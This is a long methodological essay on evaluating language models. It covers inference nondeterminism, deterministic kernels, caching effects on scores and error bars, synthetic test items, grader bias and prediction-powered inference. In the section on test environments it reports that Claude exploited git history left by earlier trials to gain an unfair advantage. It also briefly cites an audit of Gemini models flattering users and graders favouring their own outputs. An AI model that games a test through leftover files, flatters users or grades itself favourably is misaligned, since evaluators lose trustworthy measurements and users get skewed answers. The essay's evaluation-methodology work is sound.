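Someone who tests a model through a company's online service can't record the hardware or the batch, and the company may change either without notice. The evaluator can still report the provider, the date and any version identifier that the service returns, and repeat important tests on other days. A complete record lets others rerun the test and compare models fairly, but they can't learn from it how much the score would differ on another setup.

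An evaluator has to run several configurations to learn how much a score depends on hardware and serving software. Pape and colleagues suggest that leaderboards use at least a reference implementation and one fast engine, and report the difference. This need not take more computing. An evaluator with enough computing for eight trials per item could run all eight in one configuration or two in each of four. Both plans reduce the randomness in the answers equally. If the configurations' shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the second plan also halves the error from this source, to 1 point. The extra work is mainly in setting up four systems.

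A standard deviation estimated from four sampled configurations is typically off by about 40%, so it gives only a rough idea of the spread. The evaluator also has to choose the configurations before seeing any scores, or the choice becomes another forking path. The evaluator should correct known faults first. Averaging a configuration that uses Ollama's default repetition penalty with five sound ones would produce a slightly wrong score and a misleadingly wide interval.

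The third option is to make the engine deterministic, so that the same prompt always gives the same text. One way is to compute in FP32 so that rounding errors are too small to matter. LayerCast, a variant by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. Another way is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab developed these kernels, and vLLM and SGLang now offer similar ones.

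Batch-invariant kernels do without some of the methods that make GPUs fast. Gond and colleagues therefore generate text as usual, recompute short stretches in batches of a fixed shape, and go back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and controls the shape of the batch. *EigenAI* (2026) uses custom kernels with a fixed order of addition. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built an engine with a formal proof that batching and caching cannot change its results, provided that a few components, such as the compiler, work as assumed.

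The published costs range from negligible to severe.

| Method | Measured by | Speed or memory |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | Yuan and colleagues | About twice the time and memory of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Yuan and colleagues | 34% less memory than FP32 |
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | Gond and colleagues | 931 tokens per second fell to about 415 when one of 11 requests needed determinism |
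| Controlled batch shapes | *CoRun* | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels |
| Custom kernels | *EigenAI* | Responses took about 1.8% longer |
| Engine with a formal proof | Qin and colleagues | 1.36 to 3.19 times the generation speed of vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than ordinary modes |

These figures come from each method's developers, except those for the batch-invariant kernels, which a competing project measured. They also come from tests with different models, hardware and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A company serving millions of users can't accept running at half speed, but an evaluator often can, because it only means that an overnight test takes two nights.

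A deterministic mode may not work for every model. Qin and colleagues tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention backends. They checked whether a model's raw outputs stayed identical, bit for bit, when they changed the batch, the way the prompt was divided, or the use of stored computations. They also compared the outputs for text generated token by token with those for the same text supplied as a prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups matched every time. With Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every type of comparison, and vLLM's mode with one backend matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches. A mismatch in the last bits may not change a token, but an evaluator who relies on one of these modes should check it on the model under test. One way is to run the same prompts in batches of different sizes.

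Batch-invariant kernels also don't make results match across types of GPU, because each type can still add numbers in a different order. Cooper and colleagues used kernels whose order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. These kernels avoid the GPU's specialized matrix circuits, which typically makes matrix multiplications 2.4 times slower during text generation, although the whole system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, every generated text was identical on the A100, L40S and H100. In the twelfth, the text for one GSM8K item differed because of a near-tie and an attention kernel that they had not replaced, but the final answer was the same. They tested only NVIDIA chips and models of up to 8 billion parameters on one GPU at a time, so matching results across different makers' chips remain unproven.

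Determinism is most useful when someone needs the exact text, for example to audit a disputed answer or check whether a software update changed anything. It is much less useful for estimating accuracy. On AIME'24, a deterministic engine would have repeated one of the DeepSeek model's possible scores on every run and hidden the 9-point standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled answers per item when resources allow, and using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. A deterministic engine also repeats the effects of a bad default setting on every run, and it doesn't prevent failures on the machine an agent works on, such as running out of memory.

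## Caching and its effects on scores and error bars

Repeated runs can also agree because the software reused work stored in a cache. A benchmark run can involve several caches. The inference engine may keep its intermediate computations for the start of a prompt (prefix caching). The harness may keep finished answers in a response cache, along with the verdicts of any language model that grades them. Files and installed packages from an earlier trial may remain on the computer where an agent works. These caches cause different errors, so readers learn very little from a report that says only "caching was on."

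### How prefix caching works

Before a model writes anything, the engine processes the prompt and computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. The model uses these to generate each later token, so the engine stores them in memory, in the KV cache. With prefix caching, the engine keeps them after the request ends and can reuse them for a new prompt that begins with the same text. Benchmarks produce many such prompts, because a harness often puts the same instructions and worked examples before every item, and a second trial repeats the whole prompt.

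vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes one common design. The engine divides each prompt into blocks with a fixed number of tokens and gives each block a label, computed from its own tokens and the label of the block before it. Apart from rare accidental matches, two blocks share a label only if all the text up to that point is the same. The engine reuses only full blocks, so with four tokens per block, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse eight. When memory runs short, the engine discards the blocks that have gone unused longest. Whether a prompt finds its beginning in the cache therefore depends on what the server processed earlier.

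vLLM calls the technique "almost a free lunch" that "won't change model outputs". In exact arithmetic this would be true, because the stored keys and values are the ones the engine would have computed again. But a cached prompt can change the order of addition, and with it the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with a kernel that works through tokens 32 at a time and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, it needs three groups for the first part and two for the second, five in all. Without the cache, the same 128 tokens fit into four groups. The rounding can then differ by enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens.

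### Cache on against cache off

In a first test on 200 GSM8K items with a long shared prefix, Verma found that turning the cache on changed the text of 51.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 41.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 30.0% of Mistral-7B's. The test limited answers to 128 tokens, which was too short to measure accuracy.

A second experiment also measured accuracy. Three models answered five separate sets of 200 GSM8K items at temperature zero, once with the cache off and once with it on. The text differed on 46.9% of items for Qwen3-8B, 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Average accuracy changed by −0.10, +0.90 and 0.00 percentage points, respectively.

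These small changes combine gains and losses. The table gives the number of items per 1,000 with each of the four possible outcomes. Verma measured the right-to-wrong rate directly and derived the wrong-to-right rate by adding the net change to it. The results do not show how many of the unchanged items were right and how many were wrong.

| Cache off | Cache on | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
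|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 20 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | 29 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 971, with the row below | 951, with the row below | 978, with the row below |
| Wrong | Wrong | counted above | counted above | counted above |

For Qwen3-8B, almost half of the answers had different wording, but only 29 in 1,000 changed between right and wrong, and those nearly cancelled out. That is still not proof that the cache is harmless. With the formula for paired differences, the variance is about 29/1,000, so

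standard error of the change = √(0.029 / 1,000) ≈ 0.54 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.0. The experiment makes a two-point loss very unlikely but leaves a loss of half a point quite possible. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 4,500 items, more than three times as many as the GSM8K test set contains. For Llama, the interval runs from −0.5 to +2.3, so its apparent gain could easily be chance.

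Verma did not isolate the cause of the changed text. Skipping part of a prompt lets the engine finish that request sooner, which can change the requests it processes together, so some of the effect may come from batching. SGLang's *Troubleshooting and Frequently Asked Questions* attributes about 95% of the variation at temperature zero to batching and the rest to prefix caching. It describes this as a rough estimate from an initial investigation. The estimate concerns ordinary traffic on a different engine, so it doesn't contradict Verma's figures.

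An evaluator who needs identical text can turn the cache off or use a deterministic mode that supports caching. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, prefix caching works with two of the three attention backends in its deterministic mode, but not with the third, FlashInfer. The developers supply a test that compares cached with uncached processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another test, which cuts prompts of different lengths from one long text, mixes them at random and checks that the results repeat.

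### Two claims about "lossless" caching

*KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), a benchmark of methods for reusing KV caches, calls prefix caching lossless. It uses prefix caching as a control that "loses nothing", because the engine reuses stored values only when all the earlier text is the same. Verma found different output text on a third to a half of items. Both can be right, because Shi and colleagues mean that the reused values leave out no information, while Verma compared the wording. Verma's results do contradict vLLM's statement that prefix caching does not change outputs.

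Shi and colleagues had good reason to make the distinction, because other kinds of reuse do lose information. In a system that looks up documents, the same document may come after different documents for different questions. If the engine computes that document's keys and values in isolation and reuses them everywhere, they don't reflect the text that now precedes the document. When Qwen3-8B reused caches this way on questions that require combining several articles, it kept only 3% of the benefit of having the articles, even after the caches were corrected for their new positions.

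Shi and colleagues report no significant difference in quality between ordinary prefix caching and full recomputation. This is weak evidence that caching doesn't affect accuracy, because their prompts had little text in common. Prompts matched cached text only 0.6% to 21.4% of the time, depending on the dataset, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. Verma's test is more informative because every prompt shared a prefix. Based on its result, any average effect on GSM8K is probably smaller than about a point.

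Reusing a cache after a model update is much riskier. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) ran updated models on caches written by their predecessors. In one test, the models had to retrieve a single value from a list spread over 32,000 tokens. An updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 49 of 192 questions correctly with its own cache and 60 with the old model's cache. Although its score rose, 13 answers changed from right to wrong, while 24 changed from wrong to right. An updated Qwen model's score on the same test fell from 55% to 13% when it used the old model's cache. An evaluator who loads new weights onto a running server should therefore make sure the server empties its cache.

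### One trial counted five times

With a response cache, the harness stores each answer under a key made from the request. When the same request comes again, it returns the stored answer instead of calling the model. This is useful when a run crashes halfway, or when an evaluator wants to score the same answers with a changed grader. It does serious damage when the evaluator wants repeated trials, because each repeat returns the stored answer rather than a new one.

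Suppose an evaluator asks for five trials on each of 200 items, but the harness leaves the trial number out of the cache key. The model answers each item once, and the other four results are cached copies. If it gets 70% right, the results file contains 1,000 rows with 700 successes. Treating these as independent answers gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, but there are only 200 answers, so the correct standard error is 3.2 points. The reported 95% interval would run from 67% to 73% when it should run from 64% to 76%.

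Averaging the trials for each item first restores the standard error of 3.2 points, but the extra cached trials still add no information. If the within-item and between-item variances were equal, five independently sampled trials would have reduced the standard error to about 2.5 points.

Copied answers also make the model look perfectly consistent. Anthropic recommends two measures of consistency for agents: pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model has a 70% chance of success on every item, five independent attempts would give a pass@5 of about 99.8% and a pass^5 of about 17%. With copied answers, both come out at about 70%. Prefix caching doesn't cause this problem, because the model still samples each answer afresh.

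Harness developers use two methods to prevent a cache from reusing one stored response across repeats of the same request. In lmms-eval, a harness for models that also read images, the cache stores only requests that the software classes as deterministic, according to lmms-eval's *Response Cache*. A request with a temperature above zero always goes to the model. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead includes the repeat number in the cache key unless the user turns this off, according to UK AISI's *Caching*. The testing tool promptfoo similarly keeps a separate store for each repeat, according to promptfoo's *Caching*.

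Even at temperature zero, answers can vary because of rounding, but lmms-eval's cache would return the first answer every time, so anyone measuring that variation has to turn the cache off. With promptfoo, the five repeats differ, but running the same evaluation again replays the same five. An evaluator who runs it twice and pools the results therefore has five trials per item, not ten. The developers advise adding an option that bypasses the cache when every run should call the model afresh.

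Evaluators can often detect cached answers without reading the code. Long answers sampled at a normal temperature rarely match word for word, so a file full of exact duplicates suggests that answers were reused from a cache.

### Old answers and selective retries

A cached answer becomes stale when the system that produced it changes but the cache key stays the same. Inspect's cache keeps answers for a week by default, and promptfoo's for 14 days. If a provider updates a model during that time without changing its name, the old model's answers can be attributed to the new one.

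Caching can combine answers from two versions of a model into one score. Suppose a run stops after 120 of 200 items, the provider updates the model under the same name, and the evaluator resumes the next day, reusing the 120 cached answers. If the old version's accuracy is 70% and the new version's is 80%, the expected score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74%, which is neither version's accuracy. UK AISI recommends using a dated version name, which changes the cache key when the evaluator moves to a new version.

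The key may also omit other parts of the configuration. An older cache that lmms-eval still documents identifies answers within each model's folder only by task name and item number, so someone who changed the temperature but not the task name would get the old answers back. The newer cache's key includes the generation settings and a fingerprint of the task's configuration. Inspect's key covers the model's name and address, the prompt, the settings and the tools, but not the engine version or the hardware. If an evaluator upgrades the engine at the same address and reruns a cached benchmark, the scores will match exactly because the answers come from the cache, not the new engine.

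Promptfoo and lmms-eval do not cache empty responses, so that a temporary fault doesn't become permanent. A rerun therefore keeps every finished answer and retries only the empty ones. If a model scores 65% on 200 items with 20 answers blank, and a rerun turns 7 of the blanks into correct answers, the score rises to 68.5%. In a fresh run, the model might also have missed some items it got right the first time. Retrying the blanks is a correct repair if they came from a network fault, but if they came from the model, for instance because it used up its token limit before answering, each rerun improves the score by selection. A pre-registered retry rule should cover reruns from a cache as well as retries within a run.

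### Stored grader verdicts

When a language model grades the answers, the grades vary too. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that at Airbnb, the same grader's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements the company was looking for were often only 1% to 3%. About three-quarters of the machine-written reference answers also changed when regenerated. However, more than half of the outputs from the systems being compared were identical strings.

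Airbnb therefore stored the reference answers and verdicts. Each verdict is keyed by the item, the model's output, the grader's configuration and the metric, so two systems that give the same output for an item always get the same score. Suppose two systems answer 1,000 items and give identical answers to 600, and the grader reverses its verdict on 10% of answers when it grades them again. Grading the identical answers separately would add a standard error of √(600 × 0.10) / 1,000, or about 0.8 points, to the difference between the systems. The 95% margin from this source alone would be 1.5 points, enough to hide a real gain of one point. Storing the verdicts removes this error, so the comparison depends only on the items where the systems' answers differ.

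Caching reduces noise in the comparison between systems, but it doesn't make either score more accurate. If the evaluator graded all 1,000 answers again without the cache, each system's score would typically move by about a point. With the cache, the scores don't move at all, so someone who judged the grader's reliability by rerunning it would conclude that it was perfectly reliable. The standard error across items still includes the random part of the grader's error. It doesn't include systematic error, such as a bias toward long answers, which shifts stored and fresh verdicts in the same direction.

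Saberidokht rejects majority voting among repeated verdicts because it converges on the grader's usual verdict rather than the truth. That is correct, but a single stored verdict is no closer to the truth, and it can differ from the grader's usual verdict more often than a majority does. If a grader passes an answer 70% of the time, a single verdict will be a fail 30% of the time, while the majority of five will be a fail only 16% of the time. An evaluator can combine caching with majority voting by collecting five verdicts once and storing the majority. Saberidokht also wants conclusions to hold when a different model does the grading, which is a better check on bias than any number of verdicts from one grader.

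Recording a dated grader version with stored verdicts is even more important than recording a dated model version with stored answers. If a provider makes the grader more lenient without changing its name, the old system keeps its stricter verdicts, and the lenient grader scores only the new system's answers that differ from the old ones. Part of the new system's lead would then come from the change in the grader.

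### Leftovers in the test environment

An agent's trial can leave behind files, installed packages and a git history, which records changes to the code. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. It reports that in some internal tests without one, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history from previous trials.

Files left over from an earlier trial can also lower a score, for example by filling the disk. Either way, the trials on an item are no longer independent. If five trials have a correlation of 0.5 beyond what the item's own difficulty produces, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The five trials then reduce the trial-to-trial error only as much as about 1.7 independent trials would.

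Packages that the benchmark's designer installs in advance are the same for every trial, so they are part of the configuration. They can still affect the score. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, for example, the agents that ran out of memory while installing packages would have got past that step if the packages had been preinstalled. If packages are instead left over from whichever trial ran first, the score depends on the order of the trials. Resetting the environment between trials fixes this, provided that the reset also clears shared download folders.

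### Cold and warm runs

Caches have their largest effect on measurements of speed and cost. A cold run starts with an empty cache, and a warm run starts with one that already holds what the requests need. Verma timed 40 queries that shared a prefix of about 3,000 tokens. Queries took 14.7 milliseconds on average with the cache on and 84.1 with it off, a 5.7-fold speedup. When the engine could use only 25% of the GPU's memory, the speedup rose to 8.3-fold because uncached queries slowed to 129.1 milliseconds while cached ones slowed only to 15.5. A reader who saw only the speedups could wrongly conclude that the cache had improved. In another workload, where identical prompts already shared a batch, prefix caching brought almost no gain.

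Readers need both the cold and the warm figure because their own traffic will contain a different mix of cold and warm prompts. Suppose a service takes 2 seconds to start answering a cold prompt and 0.2 seconds for a warm one. If 90% of prompts find their prefix in the cache, the average is 0.38 seconds. Shi and colleagues cite a document-retrieval service in which exact prefix caching could help with only 8% of requests, and at that rate the average would be 1.86 seconds. According to SemiAnalysis' *Prefix caching*, real workloads with repeated beginnings may run faster than tests with random prompts suggest.

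Published speed-ups often describe warm runs only. Shi and colleagues time each request with the cache already available and treat building it as a separate, one-time cost. They give a formula for when that cost pays off:

uses needed = time to build the cache / (time without it − time with it − time to load it)

If the cache takes 2 seconds to build and saves 1.8 seconds of computation per request, but takes 0.3 seconds to load, it saves time overall from the second use. If loading takes 1.7 seconds, it takes 20 uses to make up the build time. If loading takes longer than the computation it replaces, the cache never saves time. Tao and colleagues found such a case when they reused the old model's cache on a set of long documents with prefixes of about 1,700 tokens, where it ran at 0.86 times the normal speed. On three other sets of long documents, typical speed-ups were 2.1 to 5.1 times.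 These figures include the time spent loading the cache but not the time the old model spent creating it.

The price of a request also depends on whether its input is already cached. According to UK AISI, writing input tokens to the cache with Anthropic's models costs roughly 25% more than ordinary input, and reading them back costs 90% less. One example in Inspect's documentation has 22 ordinary input tokens, 1,711 written to the cache and 11,442 read from it. The input costs as much as 22 + 1.25 × 1,711 + 0.1 × 11,442 ≈ 3,300 ordinary tokens, about a quarter of the price without caching. Had this been the first request, with all its input written to the cache, the input would have cost about 25% more than without caching. A report on cost should therefore give the tokens written and read separately, as Inspect does.

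To measure a cold run, the evaluator can restart the engine or, in vLLM, give each request a different "salt", a value included in the first block's label so that requests with different salts can't share stored work. For a warm run, the evaluator sends the prompts once, discards those timings and measures the second pass, checking that the cache was large enough to keep the blocks. The harness's response cache has to be off in both cases. Otherwise the second pass measures the time taken to read saved responses from a file, and a resumed run reports the cost of only the remaining items.

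## Test items written by models or programs

A score depends on where the test came from, even when the engine and caches are controlled. Synthetic test data can be new enough that no model has trained on it, adjustable in difficulty, and cheap. The term "synthetic" covers three different things.

| Kind | How it is made | Good for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template items | A person writes a problem with blanks, and a program fills them in and computes the answer | Fresh versions, exact control of difficulty, a dependable answer key | Items from one template are close relatives |
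| Model-written items | A language model writes the question and usually the answer | Quick coverage of a new topic or language | Wrong answers in the key, and a narrow range of content |
| Model-labelled items | Real users or experts supply the items, and a model writes the reference answers or grades the responses | Large samples of real inputs | Biased labels |

Generating test items with a program gives evaluators the most control over difficulty. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) generates logic puzzles in which a series of instructions changes what people wear, eat or listen to, and a final question asks, for example, what colour of socks Brent has on. The program tracks every change, so it can compute the answer. It can also vary the number of instructions while holding the other settings fixed, which isolates the effect of length and would be hard to do with problems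 collected from textbooks. Increasing the number of instructions from 20 to 50 cut the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 71% to 40%, and that of GPT-5 from 100% to 98%.

### A narrow interval around the wrong population

Evaluators can make the error bar as small as they like by generating more items. But the error bar applies only to the model's accuracy on items from that generator, which may differ from what users ask the model.

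Suppose a bank's assistant answers 95% of plainly worded enquiries correctly and 70% of muddled ones. Real customers send equal numbers of each, so its accuracy in use is 82.5%. A language model asked to write 10,000 test enquiries makes 90% of them plain. The assistant's expected score on these is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%, with a 95% interval from 92.0% to 93.0%. Generating a million more items would only narrow the interval around 92.5%. A test on 200 real enquiries would have a margin of about five points either way, but its estimate would on average be the correct 82.5%.

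If the bank knew the true mix of enquiries, it could give the muddled ones more weight. But this weighting corrects only the differences somebody has thought to measure, and the bank needs real enquiries to find them.

### A thousand items from fifty templates

Template items also provide less information than the same number of independent items, even about the generator's own population. Suppose a program makes 1,000 items by filling in each of 50 templates 20 times, and results on two items from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The design-effect formula then multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 items are worth about 149 independent ones. At a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 149), or 3.3 points, compared with 1.3 points under the formula for independent items.

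Making more versions of each template barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 items per template, 5,000 in all, it rises only to 163, and it can never exceed 167, the number of templates (50) divided by the correlation (0.3). Writing more templates increases it much more. For example, 200 templates with five versions each also make 1,000 items, but their effective sample size is about 455. An evaluator with the item-level results can average the scores within each template instead of estimating the correlation, as with repeated trials of one item.

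The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions with about 45 questions generated from each rule, it averages 0.90. The whole benchmark is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions, too few to separate the top three models. *ASyMOB* (2025), by contrast, has 35,368 variants of 100 mathematics problems. Treating the variants as independent gives a margin of about 0.5 points, and grouping them by original problem gives about 2.4, after allowing for differences in question difficulty and model strength. The variants are therefore equivalent to about 1,440 independent questions, many more than the 100 original problems.

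Reusing prompts also reduces the effective sample size. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, 8,830 responses to 350 repeated prompts provided about as much statistical information as 1,716 independent responses.

### GSM-Symbolic and the replies to it

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known template benchmark, started an argument about these statistics. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. The researchers tested 25 models on these sets. The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models were matching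 patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

Chance alone could explain the spread. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, so its scores on sets of 100 independent items would have a standard deviation of √(0.821 × 0.179 / 100), or 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 sets typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 17 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, and noted that the observed spread was, if anything, smaller than expected. They suggest this is probably because every set uses the same templates, so an easy template makes one item easy in all 50 sets. The shortfall implies a within-template correlation of roughly 0.2 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.5 for Gemma2-9B.

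The drop from the original problems is harder to dismiss. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the originals, 5.9 points above its average on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such differences by treating the original score as exact. The average of the 50 new sets has a standard error of 0.48 points, so by that test the drop is 12 standard errors. But the original score is uncertain too, because it also comes from 100 problems. If the originals were a 51st set, their score would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, like the others, and the drop would be 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Gemma2-9B's 7.9-point drop would still be significant, at 2.6 standard errors. In a later version of the paper, the researchers concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

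Their results table also gives five base models the same average and standard deviation on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions. They may have entered the same run for both versions, in which case the 24-point drop for the base version of Gemma-7B is probably a mistake.

The new problems may also be harder. In the one template that the paper prints in full, the original problem has 62 toys, but the program draws totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is equal to most of the model's overall drop, though the other 99 templates may differ.

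Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled part of this by rerunning 20 of the open models and treating all versions of a template as one group. When they tested each model separately, performance changed significantly in 8 of the 20. Chance would produce about one, so some of the effect is probably real, although the 20 tests share the same items and so are not independent. They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers, and adjusting for this left only four of the eight changes significant. The other 12 models may also have performed differently on the two versions, since a comparison with only 100 originals has little power to detect a difference.

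Scores fell most on a variant that added an irrelevant remark to each problem, for example that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The items were never released, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote remarks for 945 usable problems, and the models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant and passed only 117. On those, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and not significant.

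With 117 items, a drop of a few points could go unnoticed, but a drop of 30 points could not. The first auditor passed 12% of the items and a second passed 36%, so "irrelevant" was hard to judge consistently, but the drop disappeared whichever auditor's judgments were used. The replication provides little evidence about the original items, whose quality nobody outside the team can check. It does suggest that a model can easily write hundreds of items whose official answers a sensible reader would dispute.

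### Models tested on their own work

A test written by a language model may favour that model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the translations were ranked on each benchmark from 1 (best) to 3. The table gives each model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means it did better on its own.

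| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the texts, independent software graded | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model wrote the texts and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Writing the texts gave a model some advantage, and grading added to it, most of all for Claude. Each model ranked first on the benchmark it both wrote and graded. The texts were less varied than human ones, even though the prompt demanded variety, and 22.3% of Gemini's contained heavy repetition. Xu and colleagues chose these languages partly because the models translate widely spoken languages too well for their performance to be told apart, so the size of the bias may not be the same for English. Their comparison also lacks a neutral ranking and relies on the judgments of the other two models.

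*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written tests with human-written ones. It divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group to adjust for differences in difficulty. On tests the model had written itself, this ratio was higher than on human-written tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averaged 60% on both mathematics tests, a model that matched that average on the human-written test would score about 66% on its own.

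To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. Most of the advantage appeared when they kept the human questions and replaced only the answer key with the model's own answers. They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answers in the key, and some to topics and style. The three shares add up to more than the total, so the percentages are approximate. The experiment on topics also used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators. The main result still makes sense, because a model that writes a wrong answer into the key and later makes the same mistake is marked right, while a rival that solves the problem correctly loses the point.

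In these experiments, the bias nearly disappeared when several models checked one another's answer keys, paraphrased one another's questions and pooled their topics. These steps, combined with giving more weight to the less biased tests, raised the correlation with the human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

Grading by models can be biased even when people wrote the questions. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality of the answers warranted, and that GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from the same family. Llama and Mistral graders did not favour their families, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. Many of these effects are small, but the gaps between leading models are also small.

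### How wrong machine labels are

An evaluator can't tell from the error rate of individual labels how far off the average score will be. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a machine grader and human graders agreed on whether a response was a failure in 80.0% of cases. Of the failures the machine reported, 81.1% were real, and it caught 76.0% of all real failures. These figures imply that people counted about 48% of responses as failures and the machine about 45%. One in five of the machine's labels was wrong, but the errors largely cancelled, so its failure rate was only about three points too low. The errors might not cancel on another model's responses, and an evaluator would need human labels to find out.

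Repeated ratings from the same grader are a poor substitute for independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can instead use a few human labels to measure the machine's bias and subtract it. In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, a machine grades a large number of items, and people also grade a small random sample. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to AI evaluation. With N items graded only by the machine and n graded by both,

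estimate = average machine grade on the N items + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the n items

The first term has little random error because N is large, but it may be biased. The second term estimates that bias. The two come from separate items, so their variances add:

variance = Var(machine grade) / N + Var(human grade − machine grade) / n

Suppose a machine grades 5,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People and the machine both grade another 300, with these results.

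| | Human: right | Human: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: right | 210 | 24 |
| Machine: wrong | 9 | 57 |

The machine passed 234 of the 300 and the people passed 219, so the correction is −15/300, or −5 points, and the estimate is 75%. The difference between the grades is 1 on 9 items, −1 on 24 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 33/300 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The standard error is

√(0.16 / 5,000 + 0.1075 / 300) ≈ 2.0 points

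and the 95% interval runs from 71% to 79%. The 300 human grades alone would give 73% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 5,000 machine grades alone would give 80% with a standard error of 0.6, a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 audited answers, so even unlimited machine grading would only bring the standard error down to 1.9.

This plain version can be worse than ignoring the machine. If the machine's grades were unrelated to the truth, subtracting them would only add noise. Boyeau and colleagues saw the plain version lose to human labels alone in a test on protein models. They prefer a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies every machine grade in the formula by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The variance is smallest when

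λ = Cov(human grade, machine grade) / ( Var(machine grade) × (1 + n/N) )

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely the two grades move together. In the example, λ is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 74.4% with a standard error of 1.9 points. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

The labour saved depends on the correlation ρ between human and machine grades. With a very large N and the best λ, each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. For the failure grader that agreed with people 80% of the time, ρ is about 0.6, so 100 human labels would be worth at most 156. Boyeau and colleagues report measured gains of about 50% for image classifiers and protein models, and 20% to 25% for Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Cutting human grading by nine-tenths would require a correlation of about 0.95.

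### When the correction fails

The guarantee requires the audited items to be a random sample of the items the machine grades. If people check only the answers that the machine marked wrong, the correction can only raise the score. The sample also isn't random if the audit covers school-level questions and the machine then grades university-level ones. Boyeau and colleagues offer a modified estimator for some shifts of this kind, but it requires knowing how the two sets differ.

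PPI also treats the human grade as the truth. In IatroBench, two physicians agreed with each other only moderately, and any bias they share would carry over into the corrected score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of human audits on multiple-choice benchmarks, lists errors in human labels as something it doesn't fully model. The variance formula also assumes independent items, so with template items the evaluator has to sample and resample whole templates. If an audit of 100 answers turns up only two disagreements, the normal interval is unreliable for the same reason as with any score near 0% or 100%.

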